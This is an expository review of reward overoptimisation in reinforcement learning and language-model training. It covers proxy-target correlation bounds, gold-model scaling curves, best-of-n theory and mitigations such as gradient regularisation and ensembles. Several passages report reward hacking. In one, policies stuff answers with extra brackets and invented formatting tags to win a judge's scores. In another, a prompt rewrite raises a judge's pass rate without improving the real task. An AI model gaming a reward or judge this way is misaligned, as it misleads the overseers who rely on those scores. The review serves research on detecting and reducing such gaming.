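Both bounds guarantee an improvement under the same condition, p² > (1 − r²)D, as squaring both sides of each bound's condition shows. The tighter bound therefore guarantees improvement in no additional cases, but the improvements it guarantees are larger. At low correlations, the largest guaranteed gain roughly doubles, from about r√D/2 to r√D. The tighter bound also changes which policy looks best, because it penalises movement along the proxy less than movement in other directions.

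Both methods depend on how much more often the new policy visits each state than the reference policy does. They estimate this ratio with a second network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, and its policies still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the network for longer reduced those visits and improved the worst case even without the new formula. So part of the improvement over the published method comes from better estimates, although the new formula still gave the best worst-case results.

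Liu and colleagues left trajectories out of the worst-case score if the policy entered states that the reference policy had never visited, so the score doesn't cover the states where extremal Goodhart occurs. Including those trajectories would have made the worst case unbounded. They reported separately how much time the policy spent in such states. They detected none in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but they acknowledge that the network may have failed to recognise them.

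### What the guarantee requires

Using either bound requires knowing the correlation r, the visit ratios and, to convert the result into ordinary units, the target's standard deviation under the reference policy. Estimating r requires some measurements of the target, but only on ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the target's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. An error of 10% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9.

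Estimating r from a sample is risky when the dangerous behaviour is rare. If the reference policy blocks the ramp once in 10,000 observations instead of once in 100, the true correlation rises from 0.84 to 0.998. With the true correlation, the bound for a permanently blocked ramp is still about −4, because √D has risen to 100. But about 90% of samples of 1,000 independent observations would contain no blocked ramp. In those samples, proxy and target agree perfectly, so the estimate of r is 1 and the penalty disappears. The designer would then calculate a guaranteed gain of about 2 for the policy that does the most harm.

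If the reference policy never blocks the ramp, the correlation is 1, but D is infinite for a policy that does block it, so neither bound guarantees anything. A more varied reference policy gives a lower correlation but a more useful bound, because it covers more of what an optimiser might do.

Even when the reference policy has tried everything, the bound can be too weak to guarantee an obvious improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem where some policy raises both proxy and target, yet the bound is not positive for any policy. In their example for r = 0.5, three outcomes, A, B and C, each occur a third of the time under the reference policy. The proxy values them at 1, 0 and −1, and the target at 1, −1 and 0. The agent can replace B with A but can't avoid C.

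Always replacing B with A raises the target by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. But the first bound guarantees only that the target won't fall by more than 0.60, and in the exact worst case it falls by 0.41. A target that values A, B and C at 0, 1 and −1 has the same correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, yet the replacement lowers it. We therefore can't tell from r alone whether the replacement helps, but we could tell by comparing A with B directly.

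Laidlaw and colleagues also construct, for every correlation in the same range, a problem where maximising the bound leads to the best policy for the target. So a designer can't tell from the correlation alone, whether low or high, if the method will find an improvement. They can only calculate the bound for a particular policy and check whether it is above zero.

Overestimating the correlation r is more dangerous than underestimating it. For any policy that gains on the proxy, assuming a higher r raises the calculated worst case, whether or not the assumption is true. Choosing the r with the best worst case, as Liu and colleagues did, therefore can't identify the correct r.

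Knowing something about the target's form can rule out some implausible worst cases. In a second version of their method, Liu and colleagues assume that the target is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, nonnegative weights. In traffic, these features might include speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars. Designers can then apply what they learn about the weights from ordinary driving to unusual driving, and the worst-case weights show which features a policy neglects.

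This version had the best worst-case results when the list of features was right. When the evaluation used the true reward's features, some of which had been missing during training, its advantage shrank, while the version that assumed nothing about the target's form lost very little. In traffic, the missing feature was commute time, and a method limited to speed, acceleration and gaps can't give any weight to the time drivers spend stuck on the ramp.

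## Language models trained on learned rewards

In the traffic example, a designer who noticed the cars stuck on the ramp could have added commute time to the reward. Developers of language models rarely have that option because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Instead, they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the proxy.

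### From comparisons to a score

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. The reference policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

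1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Developers then optimise the score by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and training makes the ones that scored above average more likely. Both methods favour answers that were rare among the answers people compared.

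### The gold-model experiments

Human judgement is too expensive to use for measuring the target throughout optimisation, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

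Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. The curves are smooth only in these averages, and scores on single questions are erratic. For example, one question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

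Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. (Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that this is strictly an upper bound.) Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

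They chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd. It equals α at d = 0 and falls to zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2.

| Samples, n | d | Gain in gold score | Slope |
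|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.22 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −0.58 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The first four samples produce almost two-thirds of the possible gain. The loss comes more slowly, because d grows only with the square root of log n.

### What α measures, and what it leaves out

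For best-of-n, α measures how well proxy and target agree at the start. Let u be an answer's rank by the proxy among all possible answers to a question, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The highest-ranked of n samples has rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. If we treat n as continuous, the derivative of the average target with respect to n at n = 1 is the covariance between the target and log u. The standard deviation of log u is 1, and d is about (n − 1)/√2 near the start. The initial slope α is therefore √2 times the correlation between the target and log u, with the target measured in standard deviations. An α of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71.

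This calculation doesn't involve β. Two proxies with α = 1 look alike for small n even if β is 0.25 for one and 0.125 for the other. But the gain peaks at about 147 samples for the first and about 24 million for the second, where it is twice as large.

In the formula for reinforcement learning, α is instead the gain at d = 1, and the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The curve's slope grows without limit as d approaches zero, so Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds near zero. They tried versions with a finite initial slope, but these predicted new data less well.

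Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed errors that are independent of the gold score could slow its rise but not reverse it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since errors that depend on the gold score or have heavy tails can also make it fall.

β fell roughly logarithmically as reward models grew larger. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped a lot, while training on the same ones four times made no difference. Aouad and colleagues note that the experiments varied the amount of data but produced no formula for its effect.

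A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only kept the policy from moving further, as early stopping would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for reinforcement learning may be much too loose for best-of-n.

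Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose they divide a total distance d into k equal stages, retrain the reward model for each stage, and each stage follows the same curve from its own starting point. The total gain is k times the gain from one stage of length d/k, so the peak is k times as high and k times as far from the start. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

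Some training methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the target. That curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### Four possible shapes

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, the average target under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They determine which pattern occurs from how the target changes with the proxy rank at the two ends of the ranking.

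| Shape | Target among the lowest-ranked answers | Target among the highest-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | rises with rank, or is flat | rises with rank, or is flat |
| Gain, then loss | rises | falls |
| Loss, then gain | falls | rises |
| Immediate loss | falls, or is flat | falls, or is flat |

Integration by parts shows why the two ends matter. If T′(u) is the slope of the target at rank u, the average target changes with n at the rate

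∫ T′(u) × uⁿ × |log u| du.

This is a sum of the slopes at all ranks, with nonnegative weights. As n grows, the weight shifts towards the highest ranks, so the answers there eventually determine the direction.

For example, let the target be u − u¹⁰, where u is an answer's percentile on the proxy, written as a fraction from 0 to 1. The target rises until about the 77th percentile and then falls to zero at the top. A random answer averages 0.41 on the target. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score raises the average to 0.52 when there are 3 answers to choose from, but lowers it to 0.08 when there are 100.

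The condition on the lowest ranks describes values of n close to 0, but n must be at least 1. Suppose the target rises until the 30th percentile and falls at the same rate above it. According to the table, the average target rises and then falls as n grows, but the turning point lies below n = 1, so drawing even a second answer lowers the average. In practice, whether the average target rises or falls at first depends on the sign of the weighted sum at n = 1, which equals the target's covariance with log u.

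The theorem is also too general as stated, because it allows any bounded target. If we add u¹⁰⁰ to the example, so that the very best-ranked answers are good again, the curve turns twice. The average target rises from 0.42 for a random answer to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 25, and climbs to 0.58 at n = 100. The theorem holds if the target turns at most once as the proxy rank increases. Otherwise, a measured peak may not be the highest one.

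Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to choose n. They collect true rewards for a sample of answers and find the point where the rate of change is zero. They also test a softer rule that picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In one experiment, they reversed the relation between proxy and target in the top 5% of scores for 60,000 answers to a single prompt. With about 50 or more samples, a well-chosen soft rule gave 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer.

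### Errors that do no harm and errors that help

A reward model makes many errors, and some matter more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which ones affect reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and answers with higher logits are more probable. Training changes an answer's logit at the rate

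(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the current average reward).

An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the average, because training makes that answer less likely anyway. The exception is when the answer is actually one of the best. Errors on very improbable answers are also harmless at first, because the first factor, the answer's probability, is tiny. This protection weakens as training continues, because Shang and colleagues can guarantee a negligible effect only if the answer's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time.

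Other errors make the true reward rise faster. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.001. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and a bad answer with a reward of −1 has the remaining probability. The average reward is −0.82. Training on the true reward initially raises the mediocre answer's logit 89 times as fast as the best answer's. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and then barely changes, because the best answer is rare and its reward is only 0.2 above the new average.

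A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 removes this trap, and the policy moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability approaches zero. In the example, the cosine between this proxy's gradient and the true reward's gradient is only 0.43 at the start. If the proxy were identical to the true reward, the cosine would be 1, but the policy would take longer to reach the best answer.

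Choosing a reward model by its accuracy is hard. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the target. How often a reward model ranked answers correctly only weakly predicted how much the target improved. Excluding errors that are harmless according to their theory usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

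### Avoiding steep peaks

Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. They assume that the true reward changes little between similar answers. If the true rewards of two near-identical answers can differ by at most 0.5, but the proxy scores them 2 points apart, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Such pairs are common on a steep, narrow peak of the proxy.

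They prove a lower bound on the cost of these errors. If 10% of the pairs the policy writes are of this kind, the reward model's average prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible by at least

2 × (0.88 − 0.62)² × 0.1 ≈ 0.013,

where 0.88 and 0.62 are the preference probabilities for leads of 2 and 0.5 points.

One proposed remedy, gradient regularisation, subtracts from the proxy a penalty proportional to the squared length of its gradient. This steers training towards flatter peaks. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

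They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the final answer and its format. In the other, a small language model was given the right answer and judged whether the response was correct. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | 0.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, program | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
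| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When trained with the judge and no penalty, the larger policy ended far below its starting accuracy. The smaller policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the judge's scores kept climbing. Ackermann and colleagues found that the smaller policy filled its answers with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge wrongly scored highly. The length of the gradient increased as this began, so it might serve as a warning sign that doesn't require measuring the target.

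The proof applies to continuous actions, not text, and does not cover flat peaks where the reward model is wrong. A reward model that gave every long answer the same high score would have such a peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then cause reward hacking and make the gradient misleading, although they did not see this happen.

### Weak penalties and ensembles

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how errors in the proxy affect the best policy under a KL penalty. That policy, as before, weights each answer by exp(score / penalty weight). If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the error alone multiplies that answer's weight by 2.7 when the penalty weight is 1, and by about 22,000 when it is 0.1. (With heavy-tailed errors, no such best policy exists.)

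Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the resulting loss of true reward as growing exponentially. The weights do grow exponentially, but if the true reward is bounded, the loss can't exceed the range of that reward.

Averaging several reward models can reduce their errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of models n grows, the gap between the resulting policy's true reward and its limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the models are right on average, that limit is what training on the true reward would achieve, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake they all share. Suppose each model's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and all the models overrate long answers by 0.5. Averaging 16 models reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.25, but the average still overrates long answers by 0.5. Shared mistakes are likely because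 developers often build the models from the same base network.

The experiments compared methods by how much reward each gained for a given KL divergence. Best-of-n, with up to 10,000 samples, came close to the theoretical maximum, while three common training methods fell well short. The reward measured was the proxy that the methods were optimising, so the result doesn't show that best-of-n is better for the target. A method that raises the proxy more efficiently may also start exploiting the proxy's errors at a smaller divergence.

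### Measurements on current models

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured also occurs in recent models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and scientific questions. A cheap language model, GPT-4o mini, scored each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to questions from other datasets.

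On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The same pattern appeared at all three policy sizes.

| Policy size | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
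|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

The stronger judge is also a proxy for the true target. But Yang and colleagues argue that a judge that is too strict by a constant amount would lower the whole curve without making it turn downwards. They can't rule out that the judge's errors changed as the policy changed.

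Part of the problem is that the criteria are the same at every step. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "well-organized", training keeps rewarding that shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped a random selection of the criteria at each step. Dropping about half of them reduced the 8B policy's decline on the scientific questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points, with peaks about as high as before.

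A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) lost accuracy early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, so a KL limit would have had to be extremely tight to prevent the loss. On a set of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

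Rewriting a model's instructions can have a similar effect without training. Wahi reports that an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but didn't change the system's precision at its actual task, identifying defects.

### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the learned reward model, but the check is still a proxy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a careful derivation and to a guess backed by made-up reasoning.

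The declines can be much smaller with a rule-based reward than with a learned judge. Ackermann and colleagues used a rule-based reward to train a 1.5B model on MATH, a set of competition problems. They sorted the test questions into five groups by how often the untrained model solved them. Without a penalty, accuracy rose in every group over the first 250 steps. Between steps 250 and 1,000, it fell by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points in the four harder groups and rose by 0.9 points in the easiest. All five groups were still above their starting accuracy at step 1,000. With gradient regularisation, accuracy was higher at step 1,000 than at step 250 in every group.

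Partial credit creates another gap between the check and the target. Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb, in the same answer. One design gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave a reward only when the answer satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit sometimes got stuck on mediocre answers that satisfied only that one, while the model trained with the stricter reward learned both. Neither design is always better, because the stricter reward can also fail if the model almost never satisfies both constraints at the start.

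### Stronger reward models and stronger policies

Yang and colleagues used only one training judge, so their runs don't show how much a stronger one would have delayed the peak. As a rough guide, in the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n, halving β with α fixed doubles both the height of the peak and its distance d, so the KL divergence at which the target starts to fall quadruples. But β fell only with the logarithm of the reward model's size, so each further reduction of the same amount requires multiplying the size by the same factor again. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods that fit the policy directly to comparisons.

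A larger policy may reach its peak target score sooner. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but they tried only those two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested four sizes against a reward model that reasons before giving its verdict. The 8B policy reached the highest peak, but its score began to decline at about step 130, compared with step 320 for the 4B policy. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their peaks when the runs ended. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one measures KL divergence and the other training steps, and a larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. When the reward model gave its verdict without reasoning, target scores rose with policy size across all the sizes tested.
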